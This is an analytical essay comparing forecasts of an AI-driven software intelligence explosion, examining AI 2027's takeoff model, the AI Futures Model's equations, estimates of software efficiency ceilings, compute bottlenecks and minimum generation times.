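Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to fall as AI gets closer to the limits of intelligence, but they keep it constant in the formula because, according to a footnote, they expect it to change little over short periods. For the last step, they manually adjust two values implied by their estimates. They raise the size of the gap from 1.25 to 1.5 times the previous one, and lower the increase in the multiplier from 18-fold to 8-fold. They justify the first change by saying they expect r to be "increasing", but only a falling r would make the gap harder to cross, so this is probably a slip. With their median inputs, the two changes lengthen the step from about four weeks to seven,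 so they amount to a very mild ceiling.

The upper ends of the intervals allow for a much more severe slowdown. The forecast puts at least a 10% chance on ASI arriving after 2100. The upper end of a million human-only years would take about 1,700 calendar years even at the average multiplier of 594. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this upper end is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that, without more training compute, software progress would "slow down dramatically before reaching ASI".

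This is effectively a stall. The simulation produces it by applying ordinary diminishing returns to a very large gap, although a stall could also mean that software is close to its ceiling. We therefore can't infer from the forecast how probable a ceiling below ASI is, because the probability in its tail may reflect both that possibility and research that is merely slow.

### Converting human-only years into orders of magnitude

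The two steps from a superhuman AI researcher to ASI have medians of 19 and 95 human-only years, which add up to 114. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also includes the earlier step, to a superhuman AI researcher, and gets a total of well over a century, though it warns that one can't strictly add medians. Other forecasters measure the ceiling in different units, so comparing either total with their estimates requires an assumption about how much software improves in a human-only year.

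The simplest assumption is that every such year brings the same gain as a recent one. If software efficiency triples each year, 114 years bring 114 × log₁₀(3) = 54 OOMs. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would then produce an AI that would take 10^82 FLOP to match with the older software. Progress at this rate would reach the top of Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs after about 34 years. Every published estimate of the ceiling is far below 54 OOMs, so according to all of them, AI 2027's median path would be impossible under this assumption.

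But Kokotajlo and Lifland define a human-only year by a thought experiment in which people have to build the next AI with "a fixed hardware supply," a fixed number of researchers and no larger training runs. Software's recent gains, by contrast, came while companies were hiring rapidly and buying many more chips. With the number of researchers and the supply of chips held constant, each year adds a smaller share to all the research done so far, so software improves more slowly.

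AI 2027's formula can convert years of research into software doublings. It assumes people have done 15 years' worth of research when the superhuman AI researcher arrives, so another 114 years' worth brings the total to 129. That is an 8.6-fold increase, or 3.1 doublings of total research. Multiplying 3.1 by r gives the number of times software doubles.

| Doublings of software per doubling of research (r) | Gain over 114 human-only years | Source of the value |
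|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 OOMs | Davidson and Houlden's median |
| 2 | 1.9 OOMs | Davidson's best guess in 2022 |
| 2.9 | 2.7 OOMs | Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula with the 3.25-fold gap in research taste |
| 4 | 3.7 OOMs | Kokotajlo and Lifland's median |

The third row needs explanation. Kokotajlo and Lifland get an r of 4 by assuming that the step from a median researcher to a superhuman one multiplies the pace of research by 5. When they calculate the multipliers for the higher milestones, they use only 3.25 for a similar gap because they expect engineering skill to matter less by then. Using 3.25 in both places lowers r to 2.9.

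So the 114 years come to about 2 to 3 OOMs for mid-range values of r, and to less than 4 even with Kokotajlo and Lifland's own value. This reading follows both their definition and the way they calculated the years. It puts ASI well below a ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs away. The 114 years had seemed to exceed every limit by a huge margin, but on this reading they would fit under all but the very lowest.

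The total is still rough, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland measure software by the value of the AI's labour, so 3 OOMs in their units could be more or less than 3 OOMs of training efficiency. They also define the multiplier against a different baseline, in which the company's human workforce and chips keep growing as before. This makes little difference over a takeoff that lasts a year, but over longer periods the years and the multipliers are not quite consistent.

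A separate estimate gives a similar result. Davidson and Houlden quote Ryan Greenblatt's guess about AIs that start level with top experts. After a millionfold increase in effective compute (6 OOMs), each AI would exceed the top expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. ASI requires a lead of twice that gap, so if the lead grows steadily with each OOM, reaching ASI takes two thirds of the 6 OOMs, or 4. This is a little more than the formula gives, but it is also a guess, and ASI requires that lead in every field, not only in AI research.

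If ASI is 3 OOMs away and r falls steadily, the median path needs a ceiling at least 4 OOMs away with an r₀ of 4, 6 with an r₀ of 2, and 18 with an r₀ of 1.2. Every ceiling in the published range is high enough for an r₀ of 4, but none is high enough for an r₀ of 1.2. The result therefore depends more on returns, about which Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Davidson and Houlden, than on the exact height of the ceiling.

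### Why the forecasters expect a distant limit

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the default ceiling in *GATE*, which lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it is today, "far too low". They point out that the default in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is 10^12, but they don't choose a number of their own. Their objection makes sense given their forecast. If software efficiency tripled each year from early 2025 to March 2027, about one of *GATE*'s 4 OOMs would be used up before the takeoff began. The remaining 3 would be barely enough to reach ASI, with no room for accelerating on the way.

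Researchers usually estimate r from efficiency gains at a fixed level of ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a high value for r because they think this method misses most of the benefit of better algorithms, which is doing things the old ones couldn't do with any realistic amount of compute. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to account for new capabilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this too little. They suggest that better algorithms might bring "effectively infinite qualitative jumps".

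The chess example shows that one kind of mind can have a limit that another kind doesn't share. It supports the view that the best possible algorithms are far better than today's. It is weaker evidence about the returns to research, because it doesn't show how much work it takes to find a better algorithm.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers at Epoch AI, have a much less favourable view of those returns. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, they think r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiments and data. They think that even if r starts above 1, it will soon fall below 1, and the whole explosion will improve efficiency less than tenfold. The path to ASI seems to need 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, so on this view the explosion would fall short even if the ceiling were far away. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they expect r to stay well above 1. In AXRP's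 August 2026 interview, Lifland still found a very fast feedback loop plausible, but said that diminishing returns to software research made its course very uncertain.

### A limit on speed instead of software

When Kokotajlo and Lifland write about limits, they mostly discuss the multiplier, which they agree must level off somewhere. In the scenario it keeps rising after ASI and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, but they put little effort into that number because they thought a plateau at 1,000 would hardly change the story.

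If the multiplier stopped at 1,000 instead of rising to 2,000, the last step would take about three days longer. A plateau at 250 would delay ASI by less than three months. But if the multiplier stayed at 25 after the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, the last two steps would take four and a half years instead of five and a half months. The forecast would therefore change little without the highest multipliers, but it depends on AI becoming much better at research than the best human.

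Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI could exceed the best human's research taste by a factor of at least 1,000. They see no sign that human ability is approaching a limit, since the best researchers are far ahead of good ones. The combined population of a thousand or a million Earths would presumably include someone better than anyone alive, perhaps by a factor of 10. AI designers could also vary things that evolution can't easily change, such as brain size or the learning algorithm. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore, and they call their reasoning highly speculative.

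Greenblatt makes a similar argument in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He estimates that the median employee of an AI company is probably 10 times worse at using compute than the best one. An AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 100 times better. He concludes that for research taste, "extrapolating out another 100x is reasonable", because returns don't seem to be slowing down within the human range. His factor of 100 is ten times the one Kokotajlo and Lifland use for the same step.

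The lack of slowing among humans is some evidence that the limit on research taste isn't just above the best of them. It doesn't show how far away the limit is, and 100-fold is a long way to extrapolate from a 10-fold gap. Research taste also affects how fast software improves rather than how much it can improve. If only 2 more OOMs of improvement were possible, an AI that learned 100 times as much from each experiment would just reach that ceiling sooner.

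Critics have mostly questioned the speed as well. The critique on LessWrong is named after Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. A 2,000-fold speed-up would therefore require almost every part of AI research to become vastly faster. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic largely withdrew this objection because Greenblatt had pointed out that each milestone refers to an AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that was still bad at some essential task wouldn't yet count as a superhuman AI researcher. The critic still found the highest multipliers hard to accept, and had also objected that the last step depends on a series of guesses. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls the scenario's 2,500-fold speed-up "colossal".

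Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. Their combined median was 11.5 human-only years, versus Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but they expected the step to take a calendar year rather than three and a half months. Dividing the human-only years by the calendar time gives an average multiplier of about 12, compared with 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

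### How the forecast compares with a model that has a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden place AI 2027 towards the fast end of their range. They give about a 20% chance, based on a rough calculation, that the explosion will be faster than AI 2027's median. Their starting point, ASARA, is less capable than a superhuman AI researcher because its copies only match the researchers they replace, not the company's best researcher. They think ASARA is probably closer to the superhuman coder, which comes about a year before ASI in AI 2027's median forecast.

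The 20% depends on the initial speed-up from automation and on r as well as on the ceiling, so it isn't the probability that the ceiling is high enough. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is less than a third of Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of matching AI 2027's pace at about 20%, which suggests that they place ASI more than 2 to 3 OOMs above ASARA. In their simulations, three years of AI progress, or 3 OOMs, fit into a single year with a probability of 57%, so if ASI were that close, their estimate should be nearer 60%. Ten years of progress fit into one year with a probability of 18%, so an estimate of about 20% would make sense if ASI were roughly 10 OOMs above ASARA.

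At that distance, the ceiling would become a serious constraint. Davidson and Houlden give a 40% chance that software can't improve by 10 OOMs after ASARA, in which case no amount of research would produce ASI on the same chips. Even with a starting r of 4, the ceiling would have to be more than 13 OOMs away for progress to still be accelerating after 10 OOMs of improvement. Their distribution gives that a probability of only about 27%.

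## Checking the AI Futures Model that replaced it

Unlike AI 2027's forecast, the AI Futures Model tracks software efficiency. Its equations limit how good a researcher an AI can become, but they put no ceiling on software efficiency.

AI Futures Project also dropped the assumption that training compute stops growing. The company in the new model keeps buying chips throughout, so its progress after full automation doesn't come from software alone.

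### From milestones to equations

The model still has named milestones, but they are now points on a continuous curve. An automated coder can replace the company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher also has the research taste of the company's best human. The model drops AI 2027's requirement that this researcher be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the people it replaces.

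Software efficiency S follows the semi-endogenous law, with a new measure of research input:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × RE

RE is research effort, which is research taste T (skill at choosing experiments) multiplied by experiment throughput X. Throughput depends on the computation available for experiments, C_x, and on coding labour, L:

X = (αC_x^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The model discounts both inputs, computation and coders, for diminishing returns. Ten times the computation counts as about 4.5 times as much, and a hundred times as many coders count as roughly ten times as many. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Its median estimate is −0.155, and a negative value means extra coders can only partly make up for a shortage of computation.

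The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best in a thousand at 3.7. The best is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor of about 1.5. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, E, which is training compute multiplied by S. Its taste is therefore proportional to E^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles.

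### A singularity from taste alone

Suppose AI does all the research, and neither the chips nor the coding improve any further. Throughput is then constant, effective compute rises only with S, and taste is proportional to S^m. Substituting this into the law gives

dS/dt ∝ S^(1 + m − β)

If m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than research gets harder, the exponent is above 1 and S becomes infinite in a finite time. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes an early form of the idea, in which an AI that starts level with top human experts doubles its taste faster the second time than the first.

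With Lifland's median parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so there is no singularity. Each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the last. Taste doubles only once for every four doublings of software, and each doubling of taste takes longer by a factor of

2^(β/m − 1) = 1.2

In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the AI Futures Model, the ratio m/β corresponds to the old forecast's r, the returns to research, and has a median of 0.79. AI Futures Project puts the old forecast's r at 2.77 and 1.56 "at different points". Both values are lower than the r of about 4 in the forecast's formula, but they roughly match the forecast's last two steps. The progress multiplier rose tenfold in the first of these steps while cumulative research rose 2.3-fold, then eightfold in the second while cumulative research rose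 3.8-fold.

Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based the new estimate on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. It's uncertain whether research taste will follow the same pattern, and the time from automated coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is very sensitive to this estimate.

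Given the uncertainty, an explosion is quite possible. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, m exceeds β and successive doublings get faster. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. The chance that the takeoff from superhuman coder to ASI is as fast as AI 2027's median is also 38%, but this is a separate result, and the simulations behind the two figures may not be the same.

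### Reaching superintelligence without a singularity

The median simulation takes five years to get from an automated coder to ASI. About 26% of simulations take less than a year, and 43% take less than three years. Some simulations without a taste-only singularity also reach ASI quickly.

One reason is that even slowing progress can cover a short distance quickly. A superintelligent AI researcher leads the best human by twice the best human's lead over the median, which puts its taste at 3.7³, or about 51 times the median researcher's. Getting there from a superhuman AI researcher takes about 3.8 doublings of taste. If the first doubling takes 3 months, all 3.8 take about 15 months at the new model's median rate and 7 months at AI 2027's, so the singularity saves only 8 months in this example.

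The other reason is growing compute. More chips raise taste directly, because they increase effective compute, and they also allow more experiments. If coding labour is no longer a constraint and the company's compute doubles every year, then with the median parameters software progress keeps accelerating until it reaches about 4 OOMs a year, even though it would slow down on fixed chips. This threshold is very sensitive to the parameters, since it depends on the small difference between β and m.

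Test runs of the model also show the effect of compute. With the website's default settings, one run took 2.7 years to go from an automated coder to ASI. Delaying the automated coder until about the start of 2040 lengthened this to just over 4 years. Changing either of two parameters produced the same delay and nearly identical takeoffs, so the arrival date mattered more than the cause of the delay. The developers' best guess is that compute will be growing more slowly by 2040.

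When the loop is weak, the model can also produce what AI Futures Project calls "a fizzling out of the intelligence explosion", after which reaching ASI requires more compute. AI 2027's simulation had no equivalent, because a slow explosion in it needed only more research to continue.

### Faster personal forecasts and the 2026 updates

Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect a faster takeoff than their model does. Lifland raises the chance of going from an automated coder to ASI within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His overall median is about 2 years and Kokotajlo's about 1.5.

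Lifland's main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware. AI could design better chips, help manufacture them and automate the rest of the economy, all of which would increase the supply of compute. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks correcting unknown mistakes in the model would more likely slow its predicted takeoff than speed it up, but he gives the other considerations more weight.

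Kokotajlo likewise moves some probability towards faster takeoffs. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on when automation will arrive, and he questions its prediction that a later start means a slower takeoff. He argues that by a later start, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of compute, and the first methods to automate research will probably use it inefficiently. That inefficiency would also leave software further below its ceiling. He still wants to reconcile the conditions for a singularity with what he calls soft upper bounds, such as uploading human brains. Presumably he means that the option of copying a brain limits how much research matching human efficiency could take.

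Neither forecaster gives a higher software ceiling as a reason for his adjustment. But Lifland's argument about hardware makes a ceiling less important, since more and better chips raise capability even if software can't improve.

The 2026 updates mostly changed the starting date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Small changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff parameters also made his forecast slightly faster. AI Futures Project's August 2026 update had slightly shorter timelines and what the group considers noticeably better modelling and evidence. The original model had used METR's task-length measurements to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs. That estimate determines when the takeoff starts but doesn't measure how good software can get.

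### Where the model puts its limits

AI Futures Project describes the end of an explosion as "asymptoting at the limits of intelligence". Whether that is a ceiling on software depends on which variable levels off.

| Quantity | Is it limited? | What more chips would do |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | No, the growth law has no maximum | Speed up its growth |
| Research taste | Yes, at a level above the human range | Bring AI closer to the limit without raising it |
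| Experiment throughput | Yes, by the computation available for experiments | Raise the limit |

Throughput is limited because ρ is negative. As coding labour grows towards infinity, the term L^ρ falls to zero, and X can't exceed α^(1/ρ) times the discounted computation for experiments. With α = 0.5, unlimited coding would make throughput about 87 times as high as when both inputs equal 1. The forecasters' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding would speed up research is 2 to 201 times. Near this limit, better coding adds almost nothing without more chips or better taste.

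Because taste has a limit, AI gains less and less from extra effective compute as it approaches the best possible taste. Lifland thinks the formula without a limit is a good approximation around the human range, so most of the slowdown comes later. This resembles Ord's late damping more than Davidson and Houlden's law, in which returns fall from the first doubling.

However, software keeps improving after taste reaches its maximum. If the stock of chips is fixed, research effort then stays constant and software improves more and more slowly, as in any semi-endogenous model with a fixed workforce.

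The new model therefore makes a different limit explicit, one closest to the limit on intelligence itself in Ord's list, rather than the limit on intelligence per unit of resource. The assumption that software has enough room to improve on the way to ASI remains implicit in the model's use of a law without a maximum.

The height of the limit on taste is also hard to justify. Like AI 2027's forecast, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* infers from human researchers that the limit is far away, since tiny differences between brains produce huge differences in taste. But in the model itself, the best researcher in a thousand has only 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. A survey with 12 responses suggests that taste rises about as steeply per standard deviation near the top of the human range as it does lower down. But no survey can establish whether this pattern continues up to a superintelligent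 AI researcher, which is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 10^20 would reach if ability followed a normal distribution.

### How much room software needs before ASI

The model defines ASI as an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The AI must also exceed the best human at those jobs by the margin that AI 2027 required. The model measures that margin against the median professional in a hypothetical workforce where everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. The simulation tracks research ability and only very roughly converts it into ability at other jobs. It continues past ASI toward the limit.

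AI Futures Project ignores the limits of intelligence when it works out the condition for a singularity, because they "usually don't greatly affect the takeoff to ASI", though they slow it somewhat. Their effect can only be this small if the limit on taste is usually well above what ASI requires. So the new model shares AI 2027's assumption that the limit mostly matters after superintelligence.

We can use m to estimate how much improvement the median path needs. Multiplying taste by 3.7, the gap between a median researcher and the best one, takes 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or 2.3 OOMs. The step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher covers two such gaps and takes 4.6 OOMs, without accounting for the limit on taste. The total is 6.9 OOMs if we start from an AI with a median researcher's taste, which is probably closer to ASARA. ASI could need more, because it has to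 be just as far ahead in almost every other field. If matching the top experts in those fields took one more gap, the total would be 9.2 OOMs.

If chips are fixed, all of this improvement would have to come from software. Under Davidson and Houlden's flat distribution from 6 to 16 OOMs, there is a 9% chance that the ceiling is too low for 6.9 OOMs and a 32% chance that it is too low for 9.2. AI 2027's formula implied only 2 to 3 OOMs between a superhuman AI researcher and ASI. The new model needs a higher ceiling than the old forecast did, mainly because it assumes taste improves more slowly.

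A ceiling could also seriously delay a superintelligent AI researcher without being low enough to prevent one. Suppose returns start at the new model's 0.79 when the superhuman AI researcher arrives and fall steadily to zero at the ceiling, as in Davidson and Houlden's law. If the ceiling is 11 OOMs away at that point, reaching a superintelligent AI researcher on fixed chips takes about 1.5 times as long as with no ceiling. If the ceiling is 6 OOMs away, it takes almost four times as long.

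METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the model to give a separate estimate of how much software might improve. Its assumptions are deliberately conservative, and it doesn't depend on superhuman research taste. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises by 3 to 7 OOMs by 2035. This range is below Davidson and Houlden's ceiling of 9 to 19 OOMs for a start before ASARA, but much of it exceeds *GATE*'s default ceiling of 4.

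Because compute grows in the AI Futures Model, a low software ceiling would delay ASI but not necessarily prevent it. If software could improve by only 4 OOMs after the superhuman AI researcher arrived, AI's taste on the same chips would stop at about 36 times the median researcher's, short of the 51 times needed for a superintelligent AI researcher. About four times as much training compute would close the gap, so the delay would depend on how quickly the company could get more chips.

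## Checking whether something else stops progress first

A distant ceiling matters only if software can get near it. In an intelligence explosion on a fixed set of chips, researchers could run short of computing power for experiments or run out of useful data. There could also be a minimum time needed to train a new model, or each doubling of research could improve software too little to keep progress accelerating. Any of these limits could leave software many orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the best that the chips allow.

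### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Automation multiplies the researchers but not the chips, so its effect depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computation. Economists call two inputs substitutes if they can replace each other easily and complements if they can't. Bakers and ovens are complements, so a hundred bakers sharing one oven don't bake much more bread than five would. AI researchers may have more options than bakers, since they can design better experiments or learn from smaller ones.

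The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computation can replace researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computation per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions under which software would become infinitely good if AI supplied the labour and the chips stayed the same. The table gives these conditions in the symbols of Davidson and Houlden's law, where λ captures the waste from working in parallel, α is the weight of labour in research, and β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

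| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | With Davidson and Houlden's median values |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | Easily met (0.6 > 0.25) |
| σ equal to 1 | λα > β | Just met (0.3 > 0.25) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Not met |

Davidson and Houlden use the middle condition, so their model assumes that σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, research effort can't rise above a fixed maximum, however many AI workers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

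Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and those runs have grown so quickly that the cost of each experiment has risen faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, they get a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

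Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the data can't show how companies trade off running more experiments against hiring more researchers. The higher estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of computation. An alternative calculation gives 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, but the difference is within the margin of error.

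Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software explosion would end after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital were as low in AI research as in US manufacturing. The manufacturing figure is about 0.7, and they know of no good estimate for AI research. They also note that better programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much of scientific research without causing an explosion of progress.

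Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), uses the same kind of formula as the AI Futures Model, in which ρ = 1 − 1/σ is negative when labour and computation are complements. If the two have equal weight, unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). This maximum is about 6 for ρ = −0.4, his rounded value for manufacturing, and about 30 for ρ = −0.2. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible because a vast number of brilliant researchers could do much to improve experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

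Acceleration ends well before research reaches its maximum speed. Suppose that software has no ceiling, that 1% more labour initially helps as much as 1% more computation, and that r, the returns to software research, would stay constant without a shortage of computation. Acceleration then ends once AI labour has grown by a factor of (2r − 1)^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up | Growth in AI labour before acceleration ends, r = 1.2 | The same, r = 2.4 |
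|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 1.4× | 3.8× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 2.3× | 28× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 5.4× | 790× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,000× | 29× | 630,000× |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | Never ends | Never ends |

With manufacturing's elasticity and Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, acceleration ends after less than one OOM, as Erdil and Barnett claim. With an r of 2.4, it lasts about one and a half OOMs. Software keeps improving afterwards, but more and more slowly.

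Davidson argues that for ρ between −0.2 and 0, a shortage of computation hardly matters until AI labour is about five orders of magnitude greater than the human contribution. This holds better for the speed of research than for its acceleration. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times at ρ = 0. But the next doubling of labour then adds only 14% instead of 41%, which is equivalent to lowering r from 1.2 to about 0.5. If full automation brought a thousandfold increase, progress would jump and then begin to slow. However, companies' computation has recently grown much faster than their staff, so labour may now be the scarcer input. If it is, the shortage of computation would come later than these figures suggest.

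He has better arguments against using manufacturing data at all. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, industries reorganise to use whatever is abundant, which brings ρ closer to 0, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days.

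Better software would also allow more experiments on the same chips, as long as the AIs in those experiments didn't become more capable. The number of near-frontier experiments would stay fixed, and a sceptic can argue that only those count. But Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past decade, and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Growth in the number of researchers may have compensated for the fall, but that would be evidence that researchers can substitute for experiments, and so evidence against a σ near zero.

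The innovations behind most of the efficiency gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study work much better in larger training runs. Forethought's 2026 article on data shortages supposes that software progress would have been half as fast if training runs had stayed the same size. That would halve r, which the article concedes could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Halving r in Davidson and Houlden's distribution would lower the chance of accelerating progress from about 60% to 27%.

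In 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise by at least 5 orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Even an explosion of 5 orders of magnitude would cover less than half the median distance to Davidson and Houlden's ceiling.

### Returns too low to keep accelerating

The usual growth law measures research labour on a single scale, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks that are complements. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computation on the tasks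 it can do.

Efficiency and capability must both improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, an AI that could do half of the tasks would make research at most 6 times as productive, even if it did its half instantly. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computation over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

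This gives two versions of r. The first, efficiency returns, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The second, capability returns, measures how fast the limit set by the remaining human tasks rises. The lower of the two eventually determines whether progress speeds up, so both must exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

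For capability, he starts with METR's measurements, in which the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires humans. Combined with the assumed elasticity, these figures give capability returns of 3.45. The estimate depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research and on difficulty increasing with length, but choosing which experiment to run could take a person ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

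| | Baseline | 95% interval in simulations | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and the data are too poor for a precise forecast. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

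Tadepalli assumes constant elasticities, so a 1% improvement in AI technology always has the same percentage effect on efficiency, and the model has no ceiling. He also defines an explosion by what happens as technology improves without limit, so any ceiling would reduce the 49% to zero. His estimates are still useful as starting values for a model with a ceiling. If efficiency returns fell steadily from 1.07 to zero, as r does in Davidson and Houlden's law, acceleration would end after about 7% of the distance to the ceiling, or 0.7 OOMs if the ceiling were 11 OOMs away.

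The model omits computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is. It also treats superhuman research taste as just another gain in efficiency, whereas the AI Futures Model makes taste the main source of acceleration.

Low returns to software don't rule out explosive growth in the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how automated research can offset diminishing returns when advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. But such an explosion could involve building more chips, so a software ceiling on today's hardware wouldn't determine where growth stopped.

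### A minimum time for each round

A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help build its successor. Growth equations usually leave out this delay, as if better software sped up research immediately. Ord calls the delay the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

If every round of improvement takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is finite too. The total can still be finite if the rounds keep getting shorter. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to an infinite time, so only finitely many finish by any given date. But rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years, so capability could become infinite in that time even if each round added only the same fixed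 amount.

In Solomonoff's example, computer speed doubles at ever shorter intervals and becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, computers are only 64 times as fast by then. Their speed then doubles every month, and a gain of 10 OOMs takes about 6.3 years in total.

A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but an explosion can still be fast. If capability A follows the equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, it grows from 1 to infinity in a year. If A instead rises in monthly steps, each adding A²/12, it reaches only about 7 after a year but about 6 million after a year and a half. This growth is faster than exponential because each step improves the AI by a larger factor than the last.

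Ord finds it plausible that each round would bring roughly the same percentage improvement. In the explosion he describes, growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Capability eventually levels off as AI approaches a ceiling. Acceleration can therefore end far below the ceiling, although progress remains very fast for a while.

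Ord supports a minimum generation time with an argument rather than a measurement. An AI can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but improving the training of a new model takes months, and designing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon if nothing else changes. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

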